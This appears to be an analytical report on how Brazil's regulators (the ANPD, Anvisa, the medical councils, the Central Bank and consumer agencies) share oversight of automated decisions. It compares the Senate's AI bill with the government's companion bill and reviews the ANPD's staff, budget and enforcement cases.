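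This remedy is sensible because nobody has to choose between quick money and a correct pension. But it covers only benefits that INSS grants, so it doesn't help people whom the system refuses. These auditors don't decide individual claims, so a refused applicant has to appeal to the social security appeals council, whose panels include representatives of government, employers and workers, or go to federal court. In practice, she has a clearer route to a human reviewer than a bank customer does under Article 20 of the LGPD, but it is slower than it needs to be if the refusal letter doesn't tell her what to contest.

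### When two agencies claim one case

Several agencies can work on the same case without duplicating each other's efforts. If a program missed a tumour on a scan, Anvisa would ask whether the product was safe to sell, the regional medical council would ask whether the doctor relied on it too readily, and the ANPD would be concerned with the patient's data. Because these questions are separate, one agency could reasonably act while another found nothing wrong.

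Agencies' powers can conflict when they examine the same question. Article 55-K of the LGPD partly settles this by letting only the ANPD apply the LGPD's sanctions and giving its powers over personal data priority over related powers of other bodies. But Article 52 preserves the sanctions in the Consumer Defence Code, so a Procon can still fine a bank for misleading a customer about the same credit score. Where several consumer agencies pursue one company over the same facts, Decree 2.181 lets Senacon decide which has jurisdiction. That rule does not bind the ANPD, the Central Bank or prosecutors.

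Two bodies acted against the travel site Decolar for showing people different prices and room availability depending on their location. In 2018 the federal consumer protection department, which is part of Senacon, imposed an administrative fine of R$7.5 million. Prosecutors in the state of Rio de Janeiro brought a public civil action, a lawsuit on behalf of a group, which unlike the fine could lead to a court order and collective compensation. Decolar therefore had to defend the same software twice, with a risk of contradictory findings about what it did.

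In January 2026 the ANPD, Senacon and the Federal Prosecution Service jointly recommended that the social network X stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. The ANPD could rely on the LGPD, since a recognisable photo is personal data, Senacon on consumer law, and the prosecutors on their power to sue in defence of collective interests. The recommendation was not binding, but each body could follow it with its own measures. In February they considered X's response insufficient and made further demands.

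Article 20 of the LGPD, which covers automated decisions, did not apply to the Grok case because Grok was not used to make decisions about the people in the pictures. The case is still the better model for a dispute over a scoring program, because X received one set of demands instead of three. But the three bodies cooperated voluntarily and could have acted separately. The bill's proposed national system, the SIA, is meant to make coordination routine.

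### When two rules conflict

The clearest conflict is inside INSS. Portaria 993 of 2022 requires the records used in a decision to go into the applicant's file. Portaria 1.087, issued by the same department that year, lists the documents for automatic refusals but leaves out the benefit system's reports. Programmers who followed the second rule could therefore breach the first, leaving applicants without an explanation. The auditors identified this mismatch as one cause of the incomplete files.

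Federal and state medical council rules have also conflicted. The council of Rio Grande do Sul published its own AI resolution on 28 May 2025, and the federal council (CFM) revoked it prospectively on 5 June (CFM, 2025). The CFM could resolve the conflict quickly because it ranks above the state councils. No such hierarchy exists between the CFM and Anvisa, or between the Central Bank and the ANPD.

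The CFM's 2026 resolution is also inconsistent about disclosure. Article 5 gives patients a right to know when AI is a "relevant" support in their care, while Article 11 requires doctors to disclose and explain any use. A doctor who uses AI to tidy up her notes without telling the patient might comply with Article 5 but breach Article 11. Telling the patient is the safe choice, but patients would soon stop reading the notices if they received one for every minor tool.

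Where two rules differ, a company can often satisfy both by following the stricter one. If the Senate text became law, the bill would let a hospital skip the preliminary risk assessment, but the CFM resolution would still require one. A correction that the CFM published in March 2026 replaced a reference to the LGPD with the phrase "general protection of personal data", but the LGPD still applies to hospitals.

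### When nobody covers the case

If a program ranks job applicants and a recruiter approves the top ten without looking at the others, Article 20 of the LGPD probably does not apply. The Procon has no role because job applicants are not consumers, and no agency is responsible for checking hiring software. Labour prosecutors can sue an employer for discrimination, but they need evidence of a pattern.

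Ride-hailing drivers are slightly better off because they can invoke Article 20. But no sector regulator sets deadlines or inspects the software that blocks them, so many of their disputes end up in court.

Well-regulated fields also have gaps. A hospital program that decides the order of elective surgery might be classed as administrative software, which would put it outside Anvisa's rules. The CFM's definition of AI in medicine includes administrative support, but the council's sanctions apply to doctors, so it has nobody obvious to discipline if no doctor chose the program or uses its results. Patients would then have to rely on the ANPD, consumer law or the courts.

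The woman with the refused loan has the opposite problem, because several agencies cover her bank and she has to work out which part of her complaint each one handles. The simplest order is to ask the bank in writing for a review and an explanation, then go to the Procon if the answer is poor, and to the ANPD if the bank withholds its criteria. A complaint to the Central Bank may still help its supervisors notice a pattern.

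### Do sector regulators know better?

The main argument for leaving AI to the existing agencies is that they know their fields, and there is good evidence for it. A general regulator might not have thought to ban software that ranks the credibility of witnesses, or to protect doctors who disagree with a program. The mistake that cost one pensioner almost R$1,000 a month came from how two transitional pension rules interact, and someone who knew only software would probably have missed it.

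Sector regulators often belong to the group they regulate. Doctors run the federal medical council (CFM), and judges hold most of the votes on the committee that oversees AI in the courts. The social security agency (INSS) wrote its own automation rules while trying to meet its own target for automating more. Internal auditors uncovered the problems at INSS, so closeness does not always lead to leniency. But the binding orders came from the federal audit court (TCU), which has no automation target.

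A regulator can know a field well without having power over everyone in it. The CFM understands diagnosis better than Anvisa but cannot take a faulty program off the market. The CNJ can tell courts which tools to stop using, but it cannot stop a company from selling the same tools to law firms. Sector expertise also does not help in areas that have no regulator, such as hiring.

Sector agencies are best placed to decide which uses are dangerous and which errors are unacceptable, because the answers depend on the sector's work. A common regulator is better placed to enforce rights that should be the same everywhere, such as the right to be given a reason and to have someone reconsider the decision. People refused a pension, a loan or a job all need these rights, but different rules currently apply in each case.

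## How would a national AI system coordinate the regulators?

The Senate text and the government's companion bill would each create a national system, the SIA, that links the ANPD with sector regulators. The ANPD would write general rules and supervise fields without their own regulator, such as hiring. The Central Bank, Anvisa and other sector regulators would apply the rules in their own markets. The companion bill's main difference from the Senate text is that it places a council of government ministers above the regulators. Neither bill is law, so agencies still coordinate only when they choose to.

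### The Senate's version

Gomes set out the national AI system (SIA) in Articles 45 to 54 of his November 2024 draft. Its members are the ANPD, the sector regulators, a council for regulatory cooperation (CRIA) and a committee of experts and scientists (CECIA). In April 2024 he had left the government to choose the coordinator, but his June draft named the ANPD, according to DataGuidance's *Brazil* (2024).

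The ANPD would coordinate the other regulators without being their superior. It would issue binding general rules on what companies must publish about their AI systems, how they carry out impact assessments and how they report serious incidents. Sector regulators would keep their powers to make rules, inspect and punish, and would prevail on technical questions in their markets. For example, the ANPD could require every impact assessment to cover discrimination, while the Central Bank could decide which statistical tests a bank must run.

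Article 47 of the bill makes the ANPD the "residual regulator", with full powers over economic activities that have no sector regulator. Without this role, nobody would supervise hiring software. Only the ANPD's direct supervision is residual, although Brasil de Fato described the whole SIA that way. The ANPD's general rules would apply in every sector. A later opinion records an amendment that would have deleted Article 47. Gomes accepted other parts of that amendment, but the residual role stayed in the bill.

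The SIA would leave out some bodies that already handle automated decisions. The draft defines sector authorities as bodies of the federal Executive, which excludes the National Justice Council and state consumer agencies. Article 47 refers only to "economic" activities, so it does not clearly cover a welfare agency that uses a program to refuse benefits. The ANPD could request information from that agency and audit its high-risk systems, but its power to regulate the agency directly could be disputed.

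The draft has no procedure for settling a dispute between two regulators. They could sign agreements on who does what, investigate together or discuss the problem in the CRIA, which can only suggest action. If they still disagreed about the law, they could turn to the AGU, the federal government's legal service. Under a 2015 mediation law, the Attorney General settles legal disputes between federal bodies that cannot reach agreement. The president appoints and can dismiss the Attorney General, and a decision would probably not come quickly.

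### What the ANPD asked for in 2024

The ANPD wanted more authority than the Senate gave it. In comments on the April draft, ANPD (2024) supported a hybrid system of sector regulators under a common coordinator, and argued that it was the best candidate for coordinator. It proposed that the coordinator alone should apply the bill's penalties and have the final say within the administration on what the law means, so that a person's rights would not change completely from one sector to another.

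The table compares its main proposals with Gomes's draft six months later.

| ANPD proposal, May 2024 | Gomes's draft, November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Only the coordinator applies the bill's penalties | Not adopted: sector regulators can punish too |
| The coordinator has the final administrative say on interpretation | Not adopted |
| Guarantee the coordinator's independence, including fixed terms for its directors | Mostly not adopted: only technical and decision-making autonomy |
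| Replace the list of high-risk uses with general criteria | Not adopted: the list moved to Article 14 |
| Let the coordinator list uses that are and are not high risk | Adopted, but sector regulators write the lists |
| Treat human supervision as a company's duty, separate from a person's right to human review | Adopted |
| Require an impact assessment before public bodies use biometric systems | Adopted, for identification |
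| Exempt public bodies from fines | Adopted |
| Require a public hearing and an impact analysis before every new rule | Partly adopted, for the high-risk list and the rules on penalties |

The Senate accepted much of the ANPD's wording on rights and definitions but rejected the proposals that would have put the agency above other regulators. That political choice was defensible. If only the ANPD could punish, Anvisa might find that a hospital had misused a program and have to ask the ANPD to impose the AI law's fine. The ANPD proposed consulting sector regulators before imposing the most severe penalties, but they still could not have acted on their own.

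The refusal to guarantee the coordinator's independence is harder to defend because, as the ANPD pointed out, the coordinator would have to regulate the government itself. Gomes's draft also dropped the financial autonomy promised in the April version. The missing guarantee matters less now because the ANPD became a regulatory agency in 2025, and the general law on such agencies gives their directors fixed terms and protects them from ministry orders.

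### Why the government sent a second bill

Under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the president may propose laws that create ministries and other federal bodies. The Supreme Federal Court applies the same rule to laws that give such bodies new duties. Senator Pacheco introduced PL 2338/2023, whose chapter on the SIA creates two new bodies and gives the ANPD many tasks. A court could therefore strike down that chapter. The president could not fix this by signing the bill, because the court has held that a signature does not make up for the lack of a presidential proposal.

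Congress included a data protection authority, the ANPD, in the LGPD in 2018, but President Temer vetoed those articles because the proposal had not come from the president. He then created the authority by provisional measure.

Defenders of the Senate's version could cite a 2016 ruling in which the court upheld a Rio de Janeiro law requiring security cameras in schools, even though city council members had proposed the law and it cost the city money. But the court upheld it because it did not change the structure or duties of public bodies, and the SIA chapter changes both.

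If the court struck down only that chapter, the rights and duties in the rest of the bill would probably survive. A rejected job applicant could still demand an explanation and sue if the company refused. But no agency would have clear authority to set the deadline for an answer, add new high-risk uses or fine the company under the AI law.

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva sent the companion bill to Congress with Message 1.845 of 8 December 2025. Marques Junior (2025), a director of the Brazilian lawyers' institute, reproduced it in a motion asking the institute's AI committee for a legal opinion. In the accompanying memorandum, three ministers wrote that the Executive needed to propose how it would organise itself for the work PL 2338/2023 would create. They did not mention the constitutional problem, but their proposal is the usual way to avoid it.

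The companion bill is still a proposal. Under Article 64 of the Constitution, the president's bills start in the Chamber, so it would need approval from the Chamber and then the Senate. Like PL 2338/2023, it should not be archived when the legislature ends, in its case because the president introduced it.

The companion bill also depends on PL 2338/2023. Its Article 5 requires the ANPD to regulate impact assessments and incident reports, but the duties to produce them are in PL 2338/2023. If Congress passed only the companion bill, the regulators would have powers and almost no duties to enforce. If it passed both without changes, Brazil would have two conflicting descriptions of the SIA. The bills also use different terms. The Senate text of PL 2338/2023 regulates "systems" and their deployers, while the companion bill refers to "models and applications" and their "adopters".

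The safest solution would be to remove the SIA chapter from PL 2338/2023 and pass the president's companion bill as a separate law. Congress could still amend the companion bill, as long as it did not increase its spending. Copying the companion bill into the Senate text would be quicker, but opponents could argue that the chapter still came from a senator's bill.

### A council of ministers above the regulators

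The companion bill creates the Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA), made up of the heads of up to five ministries and the head of the ANPD. The bill does not name the ministries, and a regulation would establish the council. The CBIA would set AI policy, approve strategic guidelines for regulation and tell sector regulators how to coordinate their work. It would have to consult the other members of the SIA first, but their opinions would not bind it.

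The companion bill would make the CRIA and CECIA purely advisory. They could suggest action and advise the regulators, but the companion bill does not require anyone to answer them. It keeps the acronym CRIA but uses it for a different body, a committee of representatives from business and civil society, including people affected by AI. The CECIA would consist of scientists and other experts independent of the regulated industries.

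Under Article 5, the ANPD could still issue binding general rules on the three subjects in the Senate text, and on others where needed. It would also publish the consolidated list of high-risk uses, set guidelines on how people exercise their rights, and give accredited institutions access to data for audits and research. It could ask public bodies how they trained their high-risk systems and make recommendations. Under Article 6, its residual powers would cover "economic and social" activities, which fits welfare decisions better than the Senate's wording.

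However, the ANPD would lose some direct power over sectors that have a regulator.

| Question | Senate text (Gomes's November 2024 draft) | Companion bill (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the overall direction? | ANPD coordinates; no body above it | CBIA |
| Who writes general rules? | ANPD, in collaboration with the others | ANPD, after non-binding consultation |
| Who writes sector rules? | Sector regulators, who prevail on technical questions | Sector regulators, within the general rules |
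| Who can overrule a company's risk classification? | ANPD, in collaboration with sector regulators | The sector regulator, or the ANPD where there is none |
| Who can order an audit? | ANPD | The sector regulator, or the ANPD where there is none |
| Who can relax a company's duties? | Mostly sector regulators | Sector regulators and the residual ANPD, following CBIA guidelines |

Under the companion bill, the Central Bank would decide whether to add credit scoring to the high-risk list, if the government named it a sector authority. The CBIA and the ANPD could propose the addition, and the CBIA could demand that the Central Bank open a process to consider it, but neither could dictate the result. The ANPD could still enforce the LGPD against the bank that refused the woman a loan.

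The companion bill's criteria for adding uses would not help her much. They include harm to fundamental rights and to vulnerable groups, but omit discriminatory bias and difficulty in explaining or auditing a system, two criteria in Gomes's draft that fit credit scoring well. She would have to argue that a biased score violates fundamental rights, which is reasonable but less direct.

The council's power over the regulators is unclear. Under Article 2, the regulators would "implement" its guidelines, while Article 8 requires them only to take its guidance into account. Article 9 is stricter: regulators would have to follow the council's guidelines when deciding which duties to relax. A government that wanted to attract AI companies could use that article to ask for wide exemptions without changing the law.

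There are good reasons to involve ministers. They answer to an elected president, and AI policy includes decisions on research, jobs and public spending that a data regulator should not make. They could also push two agencies to resolve a dispute. The companion bill does not let ministers decide individual cases, so the council could not order Anvisa to drop an investigation.

But ministries also use AI on the public. If the social security minister sat on the council while the ANPD was examining the programs that refuse pensions, the minister would help write guidelines for the agency investigating the ministry's own work. The ANPD's head could have one vote against five. The companion bill does not require ministers with a conflict of interest to withdraw from the discussion. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting the council to policy and leaving Article 9 to the regulators.

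### How would it handle a hospital tool that discriminates?

Suppose that a private hospital uses a program to rank emergency patients by urgency. Among patients who later turn out to be having a heart attack, the program has sent 12% of the white patients and 24% of the Black patients to the slow queue. A nurse notices the pattern. If Congress had passed the companion bill together with the Senate's list of high-risk uses and its penalties, the case would go roughly like this:

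1. **Finding the regulator.** The government would already have named the sector authorities. Anvisa would be the natural choice for software that supports diagnosis, although other health bodies oversee different aspects of hospital care.
2. **Classifying the tool.** The Senate's list includes software that supports diagnosis, if there is a relevant risk to people's health. It also includes software that sets priorities for essential public services such as medical assistance, which would fit a public hospital. If the hospital had treated the program as low risk, Anvisa could notify it and reclassify the program. It could also open a formal process, in which the hospital could defend its classification.
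3. **Receiving the complaint.** The nurse could report the problem to Anvisa anonymously, and Anvisa would have to protect her identity.
4. **Investigating.** Anvisa could audit the program and order an algorithmic impact assessment. The ANPD could join the investigation if there was a well-founded suspicion of a violation, and could use its LGPD powers over the patients' data. The agencies might find that the developer had trained the program on past waiting times, so it had learned to repeat old delays.
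5. **Correcting the problem.** Anvisa could sign a commitment with the hospital and the developer, for example to retrain the program and publish the error rates by race. Anvisa could also require a qualified professional to take technical responsibility for the program as a condition of its use. If the program was a medical device, existing health law would let Anvisa suspend it immediately.
6. **Punishing.** The companion bill gives Anvisa the power to impose penalties but sets no amounts. Article 50 of Gomes's draft does so, with fines of up to 2% of the group's gross revenue in Brazil and a limit of R$50 million per infringement. If the hospital group earned R$800 million, the maximum would be R$16 million. Regulators could also issue a warning, publicise the infringement or suspend the program.

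A public hospital with the same program would not be fined, because Article 50 exempts public bodies from fines. The exemption makes sense, since a fine would take money from patients, but it makes suspension and publicity more important as penalties.

The wording on fines also needs correction. Because of a stray "or" in Gomes's draft, the fine of 2% of revenue could be read as an alternative to the R$50 million limit instead of being subject to it. Under that reading, a hospital group with R$5 billion in revenue could be fined up to R$100 million instead of R$50 million.

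The same conduct could also lead to two fines, one from Anvisa under the AI law and one from the ANPD under the LGPD. Gomes rejected amendments that would have banned cumulative penalties, but his draft requires regulators to consider any final penalty that another body has already imposed for the same act. The companion bill has no such rule. Anvisa and the ANPD could agree in advance on which of them would lead such cases, and it would help the hospital to know this before buying the program.

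A larger problem would arise if Anvisa decided that the triage program was administrative software and therefore outside its powers. The ANPD, as residual regulator, could step in only if the activity had no sector regulator, and the hospital could argue that health care has one. Each agency would then have a reason to leave the case to the other. Article 6 would work better if it made the ANPD responsible for any *use* of AI that no sector regulator supervises, instead of any activity that has no sector regulator.

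None of these steps would compensate a patient who had waited too long. She would have to sue, though the audit could give her the evidence.

### One regulator, many, or both?

Part of the case for a strong central authority is the ANPD's point that rights should be the same in every sector. A central authority would also build expertise in testing models, which few sector regulators could afford to do on their own, and companies that sell one program to several industries would deal with one interpretation of the law.

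Volume may be a bigger problem for a single AI regulator than lack of sector knowledge. As more ordinary software includes AI, the regulator would have to supervise almost every industry. In 2024 the ANPD asked for permission to analyse complaints in groups, warning that people might otherwise expect it to have a structure as large as the judiciary's. A single authority would have to choose which cases to pursue, and it might pass over one about a triage program in a single hospital.

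Supporters of sector regulation can argue that it is cheaper and faster because Anvisa and the Central Bank already have inspectors, procedures and powers over the companies they regulate. Gomes presented the SIA as a way to use this existing structure. But sector regulators have other priorities. The Central Bank, for example, could reasonably care more about whether borrowers repay than about whether a rejected applicant understands why she was refused. A purely sectoral system would also leave the gap in hiring open.

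The hybrid is the best of these options, but only if it is clear which rule applies when regulators disagree. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota tecnica Sistema nacional de governanca e regulacao de IA* (2025), a legal opinion on the SIA, asks how the ANPD's role as residual regulator conflicts with its power to set rules that sector regulators must follow. The two roles are compatible in principle, because the ANPD can write minimum standards for everyone and enforce them directly only where no other regulator does.

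Problems start when the ANPD and sector regulators regulate the same detail. Article 25 of Gomes's draft lets both decide how often companies must update their impact assessments. If the ANPD required an update every year and Anvisa required one every three years, a hospital could defend the yearly schedule because the ANPD's general rules are binding, or the three-year schedule because Anvisa has technical authority. The companion bill handles this better by requiring sector rules on AI to comply with the ANPD's binding general rules.

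Congress could improve either version by treating the ANPD's rules on people's rights as a minimum. Anvisa could then demand more frequent updates or stricter tests, but could not remove any of a patient's rights. The ANPD's 2024 proposal to give itself the final administrative say is worth reconsidering for disputes about those rights. If the proposal were limited to such disputes, Anvisa would remain in charge of medical safety, and anyone who disagreed with the ANPD could still go to court.

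## Can the data protection agency enforce these rules?

The ANPD can punish companies that misuse personal data, but it has finished few cases. It opened 36 sanctioning cases between November 2020 and October 2026 and concluded eight, according to its six-year review, reported in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026). It has more than doubled its staff since 2025, and in August 2026 it fined TikTok's owner R$153.7 million. But its best-known AI cases concern training data, biometrics and children, and none of them depended on the right to review in Article 20 of the LGPD. The woman whose bank refused her a loan may get more help from a consumer group or a judge than from the ANPD.

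### From a presidential office to an agency

The ANPD began work in November 2020 as an office within the Presidency. It decided cases independently, but the Presidency provided its budget and administration. It had 36 appointed posts and no permanent staff, so everyone was on loan from another public body, according to ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). In 2022 it became a separate legal entity, and in 2023 the government attached it to the Ministry of Justice.

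Provisional Measure 1.317 turned the Authority into a regulatory agency on 17 September 2025. Congress adopted the measure, and it became Law 15.352 on 25 February 2026. New directors now serve five years instead of four. The change also lets inspectors close premises, seize goods and call the police if a company obstructs them, according to PPC Land, a digital advertising news site.

The measure also created 200 permanent posts for data protection specialists, but the agency had not filled them by October 2026. Candidates must pass a public examination. The agency's recent growth in staff came from a separate programme, which the government authorised in 2024, to hire up to 213 people on temporary contracts of up to five years. In October 2026 the agency had 412 staff, of whom 171 were temporary and 188 were on loan.

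Temporary staff can investigate as well as permanent ones, but they leave sooner. Turnover was 27.6% in 2025, which the agency counted as a success because its target was to stay below 35%. At that rate, an investigator who opens a two-year case has a fair chance of leaving before it ends. Low pay is another difficulty. The agency recently invited outside candidates to apply to lead its investigations of security incidents, at R$14,419.69 a month. That is about half the private-sector benchmark for a security manager, according to *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados* (Queiroz, 2026). Banks also want people who can test a credit model for bias, so the agency will probably have the same trouble hiring them.

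### Money, complaints and cases

The figures below come from the annual report and two other documents. *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Ortunho Junior, 2025) is a presentation to the Chamber by the agency's president at the time. *3º Relatório de Ciclo de Monitoramento* (Mendes, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) is the enforcement department's review of its own work.

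| Year | Staff | Budget (R$ million) | Complaints received | Sanctioning cases concluded | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 121 | 36.8 | 1,140 | 3 | 474 days |
| 2024 | 141 | 23.9 | 4,029 | 6 | 609 days |
| 2025 | 157 | 14.0 | 4,956 (first half only) | 0 | None concluded |

The ANPD's budget fell by more than 60% in two years while complaints multiplied. The government proposed R$15.6 million for 2026. Ortunho Junior estimated that the agency needed R$24.7 million just to continue as it was, and about R$39 million to expand. He also compared the budgets of 12 regulatory agencies for running costs, excluding salaries. The ANPD's was the smallest, at about a tenth of Anvisa's and roughly half that of the water regulator, the next smallest. The ANPD has since reported an increase for 2026.

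The agency had constraints besides money. In 2025 it completed about a third of its planned purchases, against a target of 80%, and finished none of the rules on its regulatory agenda.

Complaints rose mainly because filing one became easier. In July 2024 the agency opened a dedicated online form on the federal government's website, and complaints jumped from 616 in the first half of that year to 3,413 in the second. The rise is therefore weak evidence that companies treat personal data worse than before.

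Sanctioning cases have also risen sharply, mostly because of one check on whether organisations had named a data protection officer and offered people a way to contact them. The agency opened 35 inspections and three sanctioning cases from July 2023 to June 2025, compared with six inspections and 24 sanctioning cases in the first seven months of 2026, according to Palhares (2026), in *O novo normal da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*. The check covered 56 companies and public bodies. Of these, 27 fixed everything, eight received notices and 21 did not answer, so the agency opened cases against all 21. The organisations with unresolved problems included both companies and public bodies, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026).

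A missing contact address matters because a person cannot ask for a review under Article 20 if nobody receives the request. These cases are easy to prove, so the agency should be able to close them quickly. At the 2024 rate of six cases a year, closing the 28 cases pending in October 2026 would take almost five years. Delay can end a case because, under a 1999 law, federal agencies generally have five years to punish an infringement, and cases that stall for three years are closed.

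The annual report lists nine concluded cases for 2023 and 2024, while Queiroz counts eight up to October 2026. TozziniFreire, a law firm, counted eight cases that ended in sanctions and one that the agency closed without any, which may explain the difference.

### What happens to an individual complaint

The loan applicant would file a petition with the ANPD, which is how a person reports that a company has not resolved their own request. Anyone can separately report a violation, and these reports usually concern many people.

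She must first write to the bank. The agency expects her to wait 30 days for an answer and to show that she made the request, although it accepts her own declaration if she has no other proof. If her petition is admissible, the agency then forwards it to the bank and asks for a response.

Mendes and colleagues found that 43.1% of the 2,549 petitions from a two-year period were inadmissible, about half of them because the person had not shown any earlier contact with the company. Companies answered 72.3% of the admissible petitions. Only about four in ten of all petitions therefore led to an answer, and an answer may just repeat the refusal.

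Another quarter of the inadmissible petitions dealt with matters outside the agency's powers. Mendes and colleagues count requests to recover access to an online account among these. Someone whose account was closed by a program should therefore ask not just for the account back, but also for a review of the automated decision and for the criteria behind it, both of which the LGPD covers.

JusBrasil, a website that publishes court records, was the subject of the most admissible petitions, with 71. Serasa, a credit bureau, was second with 45. So credit is a visible part of the agency's work, though a complaint about a credit bureau may concern a wrong entry or an unwanted disclosure instead of a score.

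The data protection agency uses complaints to choose which companies to investigate, so even a small complaint has some value. The agency is more likely to inspect a company that ignores a forwarded petition.

### The sanctions in the LGPD and in the AI bill

Article 52 of the LGPD lists the sanctions, which the ANPD has been able to apply since August 2021. Article 50 of the Senate text has a similar list, but the bill is not yet law.

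| Type of sanction | LGPD (in force) | AI bill (passed by the Senate only) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | With a deadline for correcting the problem | Yes |
| Fine | Up to 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil, with a limit of R$50 million per infringement; can also accrue daily | Same percentage and limit |
| Publicity | The company must publicise the confirmed infringement | Yes |
| Measures on data | Block or delete the data concerned | Ban the processing of certain databases |
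| Suspension | Suspend the database or the processing for up to six months, renewable once | Suspend the AI system, temporarily or permanently |
| Exclusion | Ban some or all activities that involve processing data | Exclude the company from regulatory sandboxes for up to five years |

Under the LGPD, the agency can suspend or ban processing as a sanction only after it has imposed a fine, publicized the violation, or ordered the data blocked or deleted in the same case. It must also consult any sector regulator that can punish the company, which for a bank means the Central Bank. Public bodies are exempt from fines but not from the other sanctions.

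The R$50 million limit lowers the maximum fine, otherwise 2% of revenue, only for groups that earn more than R$2.5 billion a year in Brazil. For a bank group with R$50 billion in revenue, the maximum falls from R$1 billion to R$50 million, or 0.1% of revenue. A bank could accept that fine if a faulty model saved it more. However, the limit applies to each infringement, and the agency can also order the bank to delete data, which may cost more than the fine if the bank then has to rebuild its model.

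The ANPD issued its first fines in July 2023, against Telekall, a very small firm that had offered lists of voters' WhatsApp contacts for use in a local election campaign. The two fines totalled R$14,400, and each was at the 2% limit for a business of that size. The other organisations the agency sanctioned in those early cases were all public bodies, which it could not fine.

In *Como a multa de R$ 14 mil à Telekall escalou*, Ávila (2026) compares the R$ 14,000 fine against Telekall with the one against TikTok and argues that the rise was predictable from the LGPD's limits. She expects data protection to become a financial problem for companies. That is likely for large platforms, but two fines on such different companies don't establish a trend.

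### What has the ANPD done about AI?

The agency has gotten its quickest results from preventive measures, which are orders to stop an activity during an investigation. TozziniFreire notes that these orders are not sanctions, though the agency can punish a company that disobeys them.

On 26 June 2024 Meta began applying a privacy policy that let it use public posts and photos from Facebook and Instagram to train generative AI. Six days later the ANPD ordered it to suspend that use in Brazil or face a fine of R$50,000 a day. The agency said Meta had not shown a proper legal basis, had told users too little, had made it hard to object and had not protected children's data. Meta then withdrew some of its AI features in Brazil. On 30 August the ANPD's board lifted the suspension after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave out the accounts of people under 18 for the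 time being.

Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World project, paid people in cryptocurrency to have their irises scanned as proof that they were human. In January 2025 the ANPD ordered it to stop paying people in Brazil, because payment could keep people from consenting freely, especially those in financial need, and because it might be impossible to delete the data. The ANPD's board rejected the company's appeal in February. In March it refused to reconsider and set a fine of R$50,000 a day if the payments resumed.

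In its notice of 25 August 2026, ANPD (2026) lists five violations by ByteDance, TikTok's owner. TikTok processed children's and teenagers' data without a legal basis, both when they registered and when they watched videos without an account, and did not take effective steps to prevent this. The fine of R$153.7 million averages about R$31 million per violation, below the limit of R$50 million. ByteDance must also delete data and carry out a compliance plan, which suspends advertising and sharply limits personalisation for viewers without an account. ByteDance could appeal to the board. According to Queiroz, the agency's November review did not make clear whether ByteDance had paid.

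**Face recognition in Paraná's schools (2026).** Teachers in the state of Paraná photographed their classes, and software recognised the pupils and recorded who was present. The state reported that the project covered about a million pupils in 2021. In August 2026 the ANPD suspended the system and later opened a sanctioning case. According to *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* (Queiroz, 2026), the agency found that the state lacked an adequate legal basis, had not shown that the system was secure or useful, and had obstructed the investigation. Teachers could take attendance by hand when the internet failed, which made it hard to argue that the scans were necessary. The state has until 15 December to present its defence, but the ANPD cannot fine it whatever the result.

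These cases show that the agency can move quickly when many people face an immediate risk. The preventive order in the Meta case took six days, while the sanctioning cases the agency concluded in 2024 took 609 days on average. The faster route is of limited use to a loan applicant, because one refusal would hardly justify an emergency order against a bank, though evidence that a model rejected thousands of people because of a mistake might.

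All four cases are about whether a company may collect or use the data at all. Paraná's software comes closest to an automated decision, because it determined who counted as present, but the agency's objections were mostly about biometrics. The agency could have reached the same result even if every attendance record had been correct.

### Has it audited a system for discrimination?

No audit for discrimination under Article 20 appears in the 2025 annual report or in the list of open proceedings compiled by Nunes, Sangoi and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Lefosse. One could still exist, because inspections are confidential while they are under way, as Nunes and colleagues point out.

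The wording of Article 20 may partly limit enforcement, because the agency can start an audit only after a company has refused to explain a decision on grounds of secrecy, and few people pursue a request that far. The agency's draft rules on written refusals would help by producing documents that could trigger an audit.

One open case could lead to an audit. The ANPD has accused Claro, a telephone company, of sharing too much customer data with Serasa. Palhares describes an inspection of a credit bureau that grew out of an earlier case about data sharing between two companies, probably Claro and Serasa. The agency sent the bureau 27 questions, mainly about whether ordinary people can understand how it uses their data. If the bureau answers that its scoring method is secret, the agency would have grounds for an audit, provided the inspection covers automated decisions.

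Palhares, who advises companies, considers the agency's demands excessive. Its inspection questions suggest that it expects companies to test whether readers understand their privacy notices and to track how satisfied people are with the answers they receive. He argues that the LGPD imposes neither duty. He is right that the agency should not punish a company for skipping a step that no rule requires. But asking about a step in an inspection does not yet make it a duty, and the law does require information to be clear, which a company can sensibly show by testing its notice on readers.

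### Does child protection leave room for automated decisions?

The Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, Law 15.211 of 2025, requires online services to protect children through age checks, parental supervision and limits on advertising. The president signed it on 17 September 2025, and the government made the ANPD responsible for enforcing it the same day. The law took effect in March 2026. In May 2026, two decrees gave the agency more duties, including overseeing how internet platforms manage systemic risks and prevent AI-generated sexual images of women, according to the ANPD.

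The agency's enforcement plan for 2026 and 2027 includes 30 inspection activities on children, 20 on AI and five on targeted advertising, PPC Land reports. The AI activities originally focused on generative AI, but a director, Lorena Coutinho, widened them to AI systems in general, including facial recognition and recommendation systems. They could therefore cover a credit-scoring program, as could another priority on people's rights over their biometric, health and financial data.

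AI thus accounts for 36% of the activities that PPC Land quantifies. In the 2024–2025 plan, facial recognition accounted for 27 of the 84 activities the agency reported, or 32%. These shares measure attention to AI, and only a fraction of that attention goes to automated decisions. An activity can be as small as a letter of guidance, so 20 activities may not mean 20 full investigations.

When the agency was preparing its next regulatory agenda, the enforcement department proposed 15 topics. In their summary of the proposals, staff mentioned biometrics and the use of AI to infer people's emotions, but not reviews of automated decisions, which reached the draft agenda through the 2024 call for contributions.

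The children's law may not have taken resources away from Article 20, because the government created the 200 posts on the day it gave the agency that law to enforce and might not have done so otherwise. Specialists who learn to examine TikTok's recommendation system could later examine a credit model. The children's law also gives the agency more leverage over medium-sized companies than the LGPD does, because it allows fines of up to 10% of a group's Brazilian revenue, with the same R$50 million limit.

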